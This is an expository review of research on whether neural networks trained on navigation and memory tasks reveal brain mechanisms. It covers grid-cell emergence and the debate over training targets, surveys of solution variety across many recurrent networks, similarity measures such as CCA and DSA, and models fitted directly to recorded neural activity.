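A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. It fires whenever the animal is at any of a set of places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call this lattice hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theory about this pattern. Grid cells come in modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. A rodent has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire in one or several places with no regular arrangement.

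Most researchers think grid cells support path integration, tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. An animal that has walked three metres east and four metres north can work out, without landmarks, that its starting point is five metres away. Some of the evidence that grid cells support this ability doesn't come from trained networks. When experimenters removed one type of glutamate receptor from the region around the hippocampus in mice, the grid cells lost their pattern while other spatially selective cells kept theirs, and the mice got worse at path integration. Theorists have also built networks by hand in which grid cells integrate movements, and recent estimates of the connections between entorhinal neurons match the wiring these models need.

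The hand-built models don't explain why the pattern is hexagonal, because their designers chose connections that would produce hexagons. Training seemed to offer an explanation. If a network trained only to path-integrate still develops hexagonal grids, perhaps grids are a good solution to that problem.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 tanh units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The loss also penalised high firing rates and large input and output weights. When they mapped each unit's average activity over the arena, some units had several firing fields on a regular lattice, while others responded to walls or had striped maps. The wall-related units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, the same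 order in which the corresponding cells appear in young rats.

But the lattice depended on the shape of the arena. In a square arena it was usually rectangular, whereas rats have hexagonal grids even in square boxes. Cueva and Wei pointed out that laboratory rats have usually lived in more than one enclosure, and wondered whether a rat raised only in a square one would develop square grids.

In the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues, in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, instead trained a network to output the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells (which fire when the animal faces a particular direction). The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, followed by a layer of 512 linear units. During training, dropout silenced a random half of this layer at each time step.

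They scored each unit with a standard "gridness" measure, which is high when the unit's map has sixfold symmetry, and compared the score with those of maps with shuffled firing fields. By this test, 129 of the 512 units were grid-like. When they retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23% of units were grid-like. They reported that no grids appeared without dropout or some other regularisation, but still concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

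A group at Stanford published *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) and extended the work in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023). They found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network scored no higher on gridness than smoothed random noise, which meant that shuffling had been too easy a test.

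Sorscher and colleagues returned to a plain recurrent network, with 4,096 units, and again trained it to report the activity of simulated place cells. This time the units' firing rates could not be negative, and each simulated place cell had a "centre-surround" profile, so it was active near its preferred place and suppressed in a ring around it. Many units developed clear hexagonal maps. With a penalty on large recurrent weights, the network could also track the animal past a wall that had enclosed it throughout training. Sorscher and colleagues used Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point search and found a continuous sheet of stable states shaped like a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The hand-built models and recordings from grid cells have the same topology.

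### How the target favours one pattern

The theory of Sorscher and colleagues explains why the place cells' profile matters so much. Take a single hidden unit and write its map as g, a list of its firing rates at every position, scaled so that gᵀg = 1. Let P be a table with one column for the map of each simulated place cell. With the best possible output weights, the error that remains is

‖P − ggᵀP‖² = ‖P‖² − gᵀΣg,  where Σ = PPᵀ

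The target fixes ‖P‖², so the unit reduces the error most when gᵀΣg is as large as possible. That happens when g is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue. Each entry of Σ measures how similar the place-cell activity is at two positions. If all place fields have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the positions, so the eigenvectors are waves, which form stripes across the floor. The eigenvalue of a wave with spatial frequency k is the power of the place-cell profile at k, meaning the square of its Fourier transform.

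Training therefore favours whichever spatial frequency is strongest in the target. Suppose first that each place cell's profile is a Gaussian bump. In one dimension, with width 1, its Fourier transform at frequency k is proportional to exp(−k²/2), which is largest at k = 0. A wave of frequency zero is flat, so training on this target favours no periodic pattern.

Subtracting a second bump that is twice as wide and half as high changes the transform to exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²). This is zero at k = 0 and peaks at about k = 0.96, so the target favours waves with a wavelength of about 6.5 times the width of the central bump. This result depends on the height of the second bump. If it is as high as the central one, the transform is exp(−k²/2) − 2exp(−2k²), and its power is 1 at k = 0 but only 0.14 at the other peak, so the target again favours the flat pattern.

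On a two-dimensional floor, waves of the same frequency can run in any direction, so many different maps reduce the error equally well. Without a further constraint, units develop irregular mixtures of these waves. Requiring firing rates to be positive favours three equal waves whose directions are 120 degrees apart, which together form a hexagonal lattice. Their sum ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two perpendicular waves ranges from −2 to 2, so the three-wave pattern has less negative activity to remove.

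The theory also explains the earlier results. Broad place fields in a small square box favour a few long waves parallel to the walls, which add up to a square grid like the ones Cueva and Wei found. Narrower fields without the restriction on firing rates give irregular patterns like the ones Banino and colleagues found.

This derivation doesn't involve movement. Sorscher and colleagues confirmed that movement wasn't needed by training a feedforward network that received place-cell activity and did no path integration. It produced the same sequence of square, irregular and hexagonal maps as they changed the place-cell profile and the restriction on negative values.

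### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how often networks that learn to path-integrate also develop grids. (Fiete had earlier helped create one of the leading hand-built models.) Using published code, they varied the network type, nonlinearity, training algorithm, random seed and output. They could not try every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common.

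A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Of more than 11,000 networks, most learned to path-integrate, but few met even this lenient standard for grids. The outcome depended mainly on the output that training required:

| Required output | Grids |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates, or polar coordinates | None |
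| Place cells with Gaussian profiles | None |
| Centre-surround, both bumps equally high | None |
| Centre-surround, heights swept densely within the range the theory allows | 1 run of 1,086 scored above the "difference of softmaxes" networks |
| Centre-surround as a "difference of softmaxes" | Yes, depending on width and random seed |
| The same, but with varied field sizes and several fields per cell | None |

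The "difference of softmaxes" comes from the Stanford group's code. A softmax rescales values to add up to one, so the centre and the surround have equal totals, much as in the second worked example. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the papers instead described two bumps of equal height, and this profile gave no grids when they tried it. They also reran the only successful configuration among the 1,086 with two other random seeds, and neither run produced good grids.

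The result in the last row of the table is perhaps the most damaging. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells this variety, the networks located the animal just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

The networks also lacked other properties of real grid cells. Almost every network had only one module, and the programmer set its grid spacing by choosing the width of the target. In rats, the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next, which a model can't predict if the programmer sets its spacing.

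### The reply, and what the hexagons are evidence for

Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues posted a reply in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that the existing theory already accounted for the results of the sweep. Sorscher's group also reported that grids survived changes in the target's width, and that Gaussian targets could produce lattices under suitable settings.

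The Stanford group's case is easier to judge from their 2023 paper, which makes a conditional claim. Sorscher and colleagues argue that a network will tend to develop hexagonal grids if it has to generate fairly narrow centre-surround place maps efficiently and with nonnegative firing rates. They present both conditions as simple biological constraints. They interpret the surround to mean that grid cells excite the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibit those for neighbouring positions. They offer the place-cell target only as a way to explore possible path integrators, not as a model of how grid cells develop in a young animal. Any other stable spatial signals with the same correlations would also work.

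This view is partly right that the theory predicts most of the failures in the sweep. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found no lattices outside the range of profiles that the theory allows. But most networks inside that range also failed, so the theory gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for grids.

In their second paper, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the reply's other claims. The new code for Gaussian targets used a more elaborate LSTM with dropout and produced square lattices. The lattices vanished when they removed the dropout, lowered the learning rate or switched to another training algorithm, although the networks still path-integrated well. The reply had shown robustness only for target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep of widths from 8 to 20 centimetres with networks of 4,096 units, the size the Stanford group had used,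 the grids were as sensitive to width as before.

Both sides agree that the profile of the training target determines whether hexagons appear. They disagree about whether that profile reflects the brain or was chosen to produce hexagons. The evidence currently favours the critics, because a plain Gaussian fits recorded place cells better than a centre-surround profile does.

A match between a model and a recording supports a theory only to the extent that the modeller's choices did not produce it. One way to check is to ask whether the match would still have appeared if the theory were wrong. Here it would have, because the same training target produces hexagonal patterns in a network that never integrates movement. The hexagonal patterns alone are therefore weak evidence that path integration is the reason for grid cells.

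Experimenters described grid cells in 2005, and in 2016 Dordek and colleagues obtained hexagonal maps from centre-surround place cells and a nonnegativity constraint, work that inspired the Stanford group's restriction on firing rates. The desired answer was also known, therefore, before anyone put these ingredients into a path-integrating network. Trying settings until a model works is normal, and Sorscher and colleagues deserve credit for working out which settings matter and why. But the result then supports a narrower claim, that hexagonal maps follow from a particular training target combined with nonnegative firing rates, and that target needs its own evidence.

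### Predicting recorded entorhinal neurons

Most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex aren't clean grid cells, so accounting for the others would also be evidence for a model. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues tested this in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks* (2021), using 620 cells from 12 mice foraging in a box. They predicted each cell's firing map by regression on a network's units, fitting the weights on 20% of the positions and testing them on the rest. As a ceiling, they measured how well one mouse's neurons predicted another's.

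The best network, a simple gated network with nonnegative units trained to output place-cell activity, came close to that ceiling. Networks trained to output place-cell activity predicted the recordings much better than those trained to output coordinates, and trained networks generally did better than untrained ones. The best network still captured about 90% of the explainable variance when tested in an arena of a different size from its training arena.

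The match to mouse neurons is impressive at first sight, since nobody had trained the network on neural data. It is also puzzling, because Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found few grid cells and only one module in networks of this kind. They suggested that a network whose activity varies in many independent directions predicts neurons better because it gives the regression more patterns to combine, whether or not the network works like the brain. They measured this variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the activity. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and n if it is spread evenly over n directions. Networks with a higher ratio did predict the mouse neurons better. They cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, though two other groups found similar relationships in studies of vision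 and hearing.

As a control in their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues at Stanford generated random maps with the same means and correlations across space as the recorded cells but no other structure. These maps predicted the activity of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats about as well as another animal's neurons did, and about as well as the networks of Sorscher and Banino and their colleagues. Predicting the neurons this well is therefore very weak evidence about how a network computes position, although the random maps are not a rival theory, because their statistics came from the recordings.

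### What is now agreed

Later work has moved away from the contested target. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) rescales the velocity input so that a step in any direction moves the network's state by a distance proportional to the step's length. It reports that this rescaling is crucial for hexagonal grids in several types of recurrent network. Also in 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues, the critics of the earlier work, obtained several grid modules without a place-cell target by training networks to path-integrate while keeping the states for different positions far apart.

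These ingredients are also choices, made by people who knew what grid cells look like. Whether grids appear also still depends on the set-up. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid-like and place-like units developed together across random seeds, but raising the masking ratio, a training setting, eliminated the grid-like units and left the place-like ones.

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington say they think the field has nevertheless largely converged. They describe grid cells as an accurate code for position that also makes path integration easy and respects biological limits such as nonnegative firing rates. They don't think sensitivity to parameters rules the models out, since the brain could use the right ones. They are more concerned about the centre-surround place cells, because nobody has observed any.

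They also give path integration a more specific role than the 2018 papers did. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagons, but the lattices of different cells are rotated relative to one another, often by about 30 degrees. When the model must also path-integrate, the lattices line up, as they do within a real module. This alignment is better evidence for the role of path integration than the hexagons are, because it disappears when path integration alone is removed. The model forms several modules only if its objective also stops rewarding it for separating positions it can already tell apart.

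The mechanism is still unresolved. In the hand-built models, grid cells perform path integration with help from cells that respond to both grid position and direction of movement. No trained network has yet reproduced that arrangement. Sorscher and colleagues found that silencing the most grid-like units badly damaged their network's path integration, whereas Nayebi and colleagues found that doing so in their best networks reduced performance by at most a few per cent, about as much as silencing other units. More recent analyses reviewed by Dorrell and Whittington found that in standard recurrent networks, units with striped maps integrate movement, and the networks can track position without their grid cells. The networks appear to build grids from the stripes because the training objective rewards grids. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that such networks and the brain seem to path-integrate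 in fundamentally different ways, even though both contain grid cells.

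## Training many networks on the same task

When researchers changed the training target of the grid cell networks, the solution also changed. Even with a fixed target, a researcher has to choose a type of network, a size, an activation function and a set of random starting weights. If those choices also change the solution, a mechanism found in one trained network is poor evidence about what the task requires, and worse evidence about how an animal performs it. To find out whether they do, several groups since 2019 have trained hundreds or thousands of networks on the same task and compared them, and their first results seemed to contradict each other.

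### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used plain RNNs and three gated types, including the LSTM. They combined each type with two activation functions, tanh and ReLU (which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged), three sizes (64, 128 or 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starting points.

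All three tasks came from earlier work. In Sussillo and Barak's task, often called the flip-flop, the network had to remember the last pulse on each of three input lines. In the second, it produced a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. The third was a version of the monkeys' colour-and-motion task, in which a cue indicated which of two noisy inputs the network should add up.

The researchers compared the geometry of two networks by feeding both the same inputs and applying canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of each network's units such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a variant called SVCCA, which first discards the directions in which each network's activity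 varies little, typically keeping about 95% of the total variance.

Because CCA can choose any weights, it ignores rotation and stretching of the activity, but not nonlinear distortions. Suppose one network stores a quantity x as x, another stores it as x³, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each network's activity determines the other's exactly, but their correlation is only 0.92. Changing the activation function can distort activity in a similar way, which lowers the CCA score without changing what the network computes.

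By this measure, the networks clustered by type and by activation function in all three tasks. Another common measure of geometry gave similar results.

The fixed points were much more alike. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues summarised each network as a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it went, which gave the probability of moving from one fixed point to another. The graphs were very similar across all types of network, with a stable point for each of the eight possible memories and saddles leading between them. In the sine-wave task, every network had one fixed point for each frequency, and the activity circled around it. In the integration task, all types of network had an approximate line attractor in each context.

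The networks still differed in some ways. Their line attractors clustered somewhat by activation function, and plain networks stored the running total along a single direction, while gated networks spread it over many. The researchers could compare graphs only between networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded those with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the population. The discarded networks were the most likely to solve the task differently, but there were too few to overturn the result.

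The most worrying finding came when the researchers ran some untrained networks on the inputs of the integration task. A trained tanh network's activity correlated more strongly with that of the untrained networks, which can't do the task, than with that of a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average closer to each other than to the tanh networks. A high CCA score between a model and cortex could therefore come from an incidental feature such as the shape of the units' responses, so an untrained network of the same design is a necessary baseline.

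### Tasks that allow several solutions

The shared fixed points suggested that a task largely determines its solution. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found otherwise, beginning with a network of just two neurons:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x)

The network's state starts at (1, 0), and its only task is to reach (0, 1) ten time units later. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks, each with four weights, from random starting weights and found qualitatively different solutions. In some, the state settled at a stable fixed point near the target. In others, it entered a limit cycle, a closed loop that it repeats, which passed near the target at the right moment. In others, it passed through the target and then decayed to zero. The task sets no requirement for what happens after the ten time units,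 so training did not favour any of these solutions over the others. Some solutions formed a continuous band in the space of weights, while others lay in separate regions, and the starting weights largely determined where a network ended up.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks from the neuroscience literature:

- **Delayed discrimination.** The network receives two pulses separated by a delay and reports which was larger.
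- **Interval discrimination.** It reports which of two intervals was longer.
- **Interval reproduction.** It receives a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse and has to respond after the same interval again.

The training intervals in the reproduction task ranged from 20 to 50 time steps. In one network, the Ready pulse started a countdown from the longest interval, and the Set pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on the same path, so that the right amount of time remained. In another, the Set pulse sent the activity to a separate region of state space. Both networks were accurate on the intervals they had learned. But when the Set pulse came too late, the first network's countdown ran out and it responded before the pulse arrived.

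In a delayed discrimination task, one network stored the size of the first pulse by settling at a slow point, and another stored it by moving around a limit cycle. The oscillation didn't show in the output during ordinary trials, but it did when the researchers used larger pulses and longer delays than in training.

Fixed points alone describe such networks poorly, because the tasks depend on activity that is still changing. Turner and colleagues therefore ran each network for a long time, with and without task inputs, and merged states that had the same output, the same past and the same future. This reduced every network to a small graph. The 400 networks on each task fell into a few types, and in interval reproduction four types accounted for 93% of them. Gated networks had a different mix of types, and the most common type among networks with one kind of gate did not occur in any of the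 400 plain networks.

An experimenter who records from an animal usually sees only ordinary trials. To imitate this, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a network's type from its activity on the inputs used in training. The classifier did better than chance but confused the two most common types in interval reproduction, which behaved alike until after the response. Recordings from ordinary trials, however good, may therefore fail to distinguish some mechanisms.

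Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch their average activity between four frequency bands, from 4–7 Hz up to 30–50 Hz. The loss measured only how much of the signal's power lay in the requested band. Slow rhythms involved many units, while a small group of fast units dominated the fast rhythms. In every run, the units that produced the slowest rhythm formed a largely separate group. But how a network switched between two given rhythms varied from run to run. Sometimes different units became active, sometimes the average activity of the whole network shifted, and sometimes the units changed their relative timing so that one frequency cancelled out in the average.

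Turner and colleagues describe their results as "superficially opposite" to those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They say the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks and the use of unexpected inputs. The choice of tasks seems to matter more, because when they gave unexpected inputs to networks trained on context-dependent integration, one of the tasks in the 2019 survey, the responses varied in degree but not in kind.

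They conjecture that the important difference between the tasks is when the network has to produce an informative output. In the flip-flop task it must output its memory at every time step, so it needs a lasting state for each of the eight answers. In the timing tasks it gives one answer at the end, and many different paths can lead to that answer. If they are right, the result for integration may not carry over fully to the monkeys that judged colour or motion, because the monkeys gave a single answer at the end of the trial, while the networks in the 2019 survey reported a running total throughout.

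### Measuring how much solutions vary

Both surveys sorted networks by eye or with a graph designed for the purpose. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead quantified solution degeneracy, the variety of internal solutions among networks that perform a task equally well. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine waves and path integration. They trained 50 networks per condition and stopped when the loss reached a set threshold, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

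They measured variety in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the trial length (or, in delayed discrimination, the delay) and measured how widely the networks' errors varied. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after matching their units as well as possible, since unit numbering is arbitrary. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023.

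DSA compares how activity changes from one moment to the next. It first joins each state to several of the states before it, giving a longer list of numbers. It then finds the matrix A that best predicts the next list from the current one. Nonlinear dynamics often become nearly linear when described with enough measurements, so one matrix can summarise a good deal of a network's behaviour. The distance between networks x and y is

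d(Aₓ, A_y) = min over C of ‖Aₓ − C A_y C⁻¹‖

where C can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero if turning one network's axes makes the two matrices identical. CCA, by contrast, treats each moment as a separate sample, so shuffling the time steps of both networks in the same way would leave its score unchanged.

As a baseline, Huang and colleagues split the activity of a single network into two halves and computed the distance between the halves. The distances between different networks were on average about ten times larger, so the differences were not just measurement noise.

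They then varied four factors:

| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made the tasks more complex mainly by adding input and output channels, so that each network had to solve several copies of a task at once. For delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and adding an output for the size of the difference between the pulses. All these changes made the networks' dynamics more alike.

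Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity. A network can sometimes solve a task with only small adjustments to its initial random responses, which is called lazy learning, so its solution depends heavily on the random start. With stronger feature learning, networks converge on similar dynamics, but their weights move further from their different starting points and end up further apart. This probably also explains why harder tasks made the weights less alike, since those tasks changed the networks more. Stronger feature learning also made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, perhaps because the networks fitted the training trials too closely.

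Size had the effect shown in the table when Huang and colleagues held the strength of feature learning constant. Otherwise, making a network larger tends to make its learning lazier, which can make the dynamics less alike. Networks also became more alike on every measure with either kind of regularisation, a penalty that pushed many weights to zero or one that restricted the weight matrix to a few main patterns.

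The four factors that reliably changed the DSA distance had no uniform effect on geometric similarity, as measured by SVCCA. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether two networks share a solution, depending on which measure they use.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, showed that DSA, too, can misjudge whether two systems have the same dynamics. They argue that the dynamics are the same if the systems are conjugate, meaning that one is a relabelling of the other. If f and g are the rules that advance the two systems by one step, the systems are conjugate when there is a one-to-one relabelling h for which h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, so that stepping and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then stepping. DSA can report a large distance between conjugate systems, because the right relabelling need not be a rotation. It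 can also report a small distance between systems that are not conjugate, because a rotation of the matrices need not correspond to any relabelling of states.

The earlier two-variable example shows the problem. The matrices for a = 2 and a = 0 have the same eigenvalues, but no rotation turns one into the other, and putting them directly into the formula gives a distance of 1.66. Without input, the system with a = 2 becomes exactly the system with a = 0 if we use x₁ + 2x₂ as the new x₁. The real difference is in how the input enters, since the same pulse moves the choice by 2 in one system and not at all in the other. Godara and colleagues' definition of conjugacy doesn't cover this difference because it applies to systems that run without inputs.

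Their method searches only among relabellings of states. They tested it on a simple equation that can either settle down or behave chaotically, and on relabelled copies of that equation. Their method recognised the copies and DSA did not, but they had given their method a family of relabellings that included the correct one. Nobody has such a family when comparing two trained networks, let alone a network and a brain.

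Huang and colleagues' numbers are still informative because they compare networks of the same type on the same task, using the same DSA settings. The averages show whether solutions became more or less similar, but not how many distinct mechanisms remained. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The effect of task complexity fits an idea from philosophy of science called the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021). It says that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more they resemble each other. If the principle holds, a network and a brain that both solve a hard enough problem should be similar inside, even though training and evolution work differently.

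Huang and colleagues regard their results as empirical support for the principle. Within the range tested, the results for dynamics do support it, but the results for weights went in the opposite direction, so whether the principle holds depends on whether a "solution" means a network's dynamics or its weights. Even the hardest versions were small laboratory tasks with a few extra channels or a longer delay.

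*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned the idea into theorems about layered networks. It distinguishes weak alignment, where a linear map converts one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match one to one apart from their scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, then every unit whose nonlinearity the task uses must have a matching unit in the other network. This is because each ReLU unit puts a kink in the response where it switches on, and a linear map can't remove a kink or move it to another unit.

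The theorem guarantees that if solving the task takes at least m such units in a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match. For example, if the task needs 20 units in a layer of 100, at least 20% must match. In a minimal network, where the task needs every unit, they all match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through the earlier ones. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

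That conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which cover minimal networks and assume that the two networks being compared are already linearly aligned somewhere. Cortex does many jobs at once and is unlikely to be a minimal solution to any one of them. The argument is most plausible for demanding tasks such as recognising objects in natural images. Simple tasks, such as remembering three bits or adding up two inputs, leave much more room for different solutions.

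### When agreement comes from the training method

If 30 networks with different random seeds all reach the same solution, the task may still not require it, because the networks also share a training method. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, with small weights and a few fixed points or other low-dimensional structures. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, might explain why the networks agree even if the task has other solutions that training rarely reaches.

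Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this. For each of three tasks they trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four scales of starting weights. In context-dependent integration, all 40 found the familiar line attractors. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + λ·S

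S measures how well weighted sums of the new network's activity predict the activity of an ordinary network that had already learned the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. S excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, since two networks that give the same answers must share that part. A third network could then be penalized for resembling either of the first two.

The penalty applied to how well the new network's activity predicts the old network's. If it had applied to the reverse prediction, the new network could have reduced it by keeping the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity that the old network couldn't predict. Adding such activity doesn't reduce the penalty on prediction from new to old, because the old solution can still be read out from the new network.

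The penalised networks learned the integration task without line attractors. Their activity oscillated, and the fixed points that remained were unstable and did not directly store the running total. On the flip-flop task, one penalised network had no stable fixed points for any of the eight memories. Another had fixed points in the right places, but they were unstable. The outputs of these networks were slightly but noticeably imperfect. A third task required remembering an angle. Ordinary networks held it on a ring of stable states, while a penalised network held it in activity that kept rotating.

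These solutions sometimes worked better than the usual ones under difficult conditions. The ordinary networks generally did better under the training conditions, but one penalised network was moderately better at integration when the inputs were very noisy, and another was clearly better at remembering angles when both the noise and the memory load were high.

In their 2019 survey, Maheswaranathan and colleagues varied the network type, size, activation function, weight regularisation and seed, but they trained every network by gradient descent, and nothing in the loss pushed a network away from the solution that the others had found. The survey therefore shows that this kind of training finds the same fixed points across many designs, but not that the task requires them, and the penalised networks are direct evidence that it doesn't. Training more seeds won't help, since every seed is subject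 to the same bias. Qian and Pehlevan point out that even the 1,000 networks that Pagan and colleagues trained on a similar task covered only one small region of the range of solutions compatible with neural data.

Recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex count against the particular solutions that the penalised integration networks learned. In those networks, a simple linear readout often failed to recover the irrelevant input, and the context was also harder to read out linearly. In the monkeys, the strength of both inputs could be read out along fairly fixed directions in both contexts. Qian and Pehlevan accept that their networks may be unrealistic in this respect, but argue that unrealistic solutions are needed to find out when and why the simple ones match biology. That seems right, because a match between an ordinary network and a recording is more informative once somebody has built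 a working alternative that doesn't match.

Mixtures of the two solutions are harder to rule out, because a network with a separate group of units for each solution might still have realistic overall activity. Qian and Pehlevan suggest this possibility but did not train such a network.

### What a brain might economise on

Training favours small weights, but a brain also has to limit the energy it spends on activity and cope with noise. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, worked out how each of these pressures changes the solution to a very simple task. A linear network receives a brief pulse and has to output the pulse's size after a delay τ. The task doesn't restrict the output at any other time.

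Among networks that solve the task, the one with the smallest weights has a single persistent pattern of activity. The pulse enters, persists and leaves along the same direction, much as on a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small starting weights finds such a solution, which explains the simplicity bias in this case.

A network can keep its total activity lower by passing a faint signal along a chain of patterns than by holding a constant signal throughout the delay. Each pattern amplifies the signal for the next, so the signal becomes strong only when it is needed. Longer chains require less activity. For a network of N units, the total can't be lower than τ/N, and a chain comes within a constant factor of that limit.

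The chain is sensitive to noise, and a short argument shows why it has to be. Let x(t) be the activity at time t after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) measure how strongly a small push in each direction at time t would change the final output. The activity at any moment during the delay has to produce a final output of 1, so q(t) · x(t) = 1 throughout. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so if x is small, q must be large. Adding up over the delay gives

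Eₓ · E_q ≥ τ²

where Eₓ is the total squared activity and E_q, the total squared sensitivity, sets how much noise reaches the output. A network at this limit can halve its activity cost only by doubling the variance of the noise in its output.

Qian and Pehlevan found similar trade-offs in nonlinear networks that they trained with penalties on weights and activity. When the penalty on weights was strong, the networks stored a memory in stable fixed points. When it fell below a certain level relative to the penalty on activity, networks trained on the same task had no stable fixed points, and their activity followed a timed path that peaked when the answer was due.

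In the networks that kept their activity low, the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output. A weak signal early in the chain affected the output more than a strong one near its end. Analyses of recordings often begin by keeping only the directions with the most variance, as Mante and colleagues did. This step could discard the directions that control the decision.

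Other groups have reported such a mismatch in the mouse anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce the average time course of choice-related activity recorded there while mice remembered which way to respond. They fitted the activity only until just after the signal to respond, then checked how well the networks predicted the rest. Networks penalised heavily for large weights held their activity for too long, and those penalised heavily for high activity lost it too quickly. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate balance of the two penalties predicted it best. In those networks, pushing the activity along some low-variance directions could also flip the choice.

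The researchers helped the networks somewhat by training them on a summary of the mouse recordings and trying a range of penalties and noise levels. But the comparison also gives a reason why cortex might use a solution that ordinary training rarely finds.

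## Models fitted directly to recorded activity

Because a network can solve the same task in several ways, some researchers narrow down the solutions by fitting the model to recorded neural activity. The loss then measures how far the model's firing rates are from the recorded ones. In the simplest case, it is the squared difference averaged over neurons, time points and trial types. Some methods add a second term for the animal's choices.

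Fitting a model directly to recorded activity is a stricter test than the comparison in the original monkey study. The network of Mante and colleagues shared the main features of the monkeys' average trajectories, but none of its units corresponded to a particular neuron, and it didn't reproduce the varied time courses of individual cells. A fitted model has to account for those time courses, and the remaining error measures how well it does. Researchers can then fit two rival mechanisms to the same data and compare the errors. Several groups have fitted models to the recordings from monkeys A and F, so their disagreements come from the models rather than from differences between animals.

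### More than one direction per signal

Mante and colleagues gave each task variable a single axis in state space. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, allowed each variable several. For one type of trial, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, they modelled the activity as

Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + noise

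where x₁ is the value of the first variable (say, the strength and direction of the motion), the columns of W₁ are the directions that carry it, and S₁ describes how activity along each direction changes over time. They added directions one at a time, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Every variable needed at least two directions, and in monkey A at least three.

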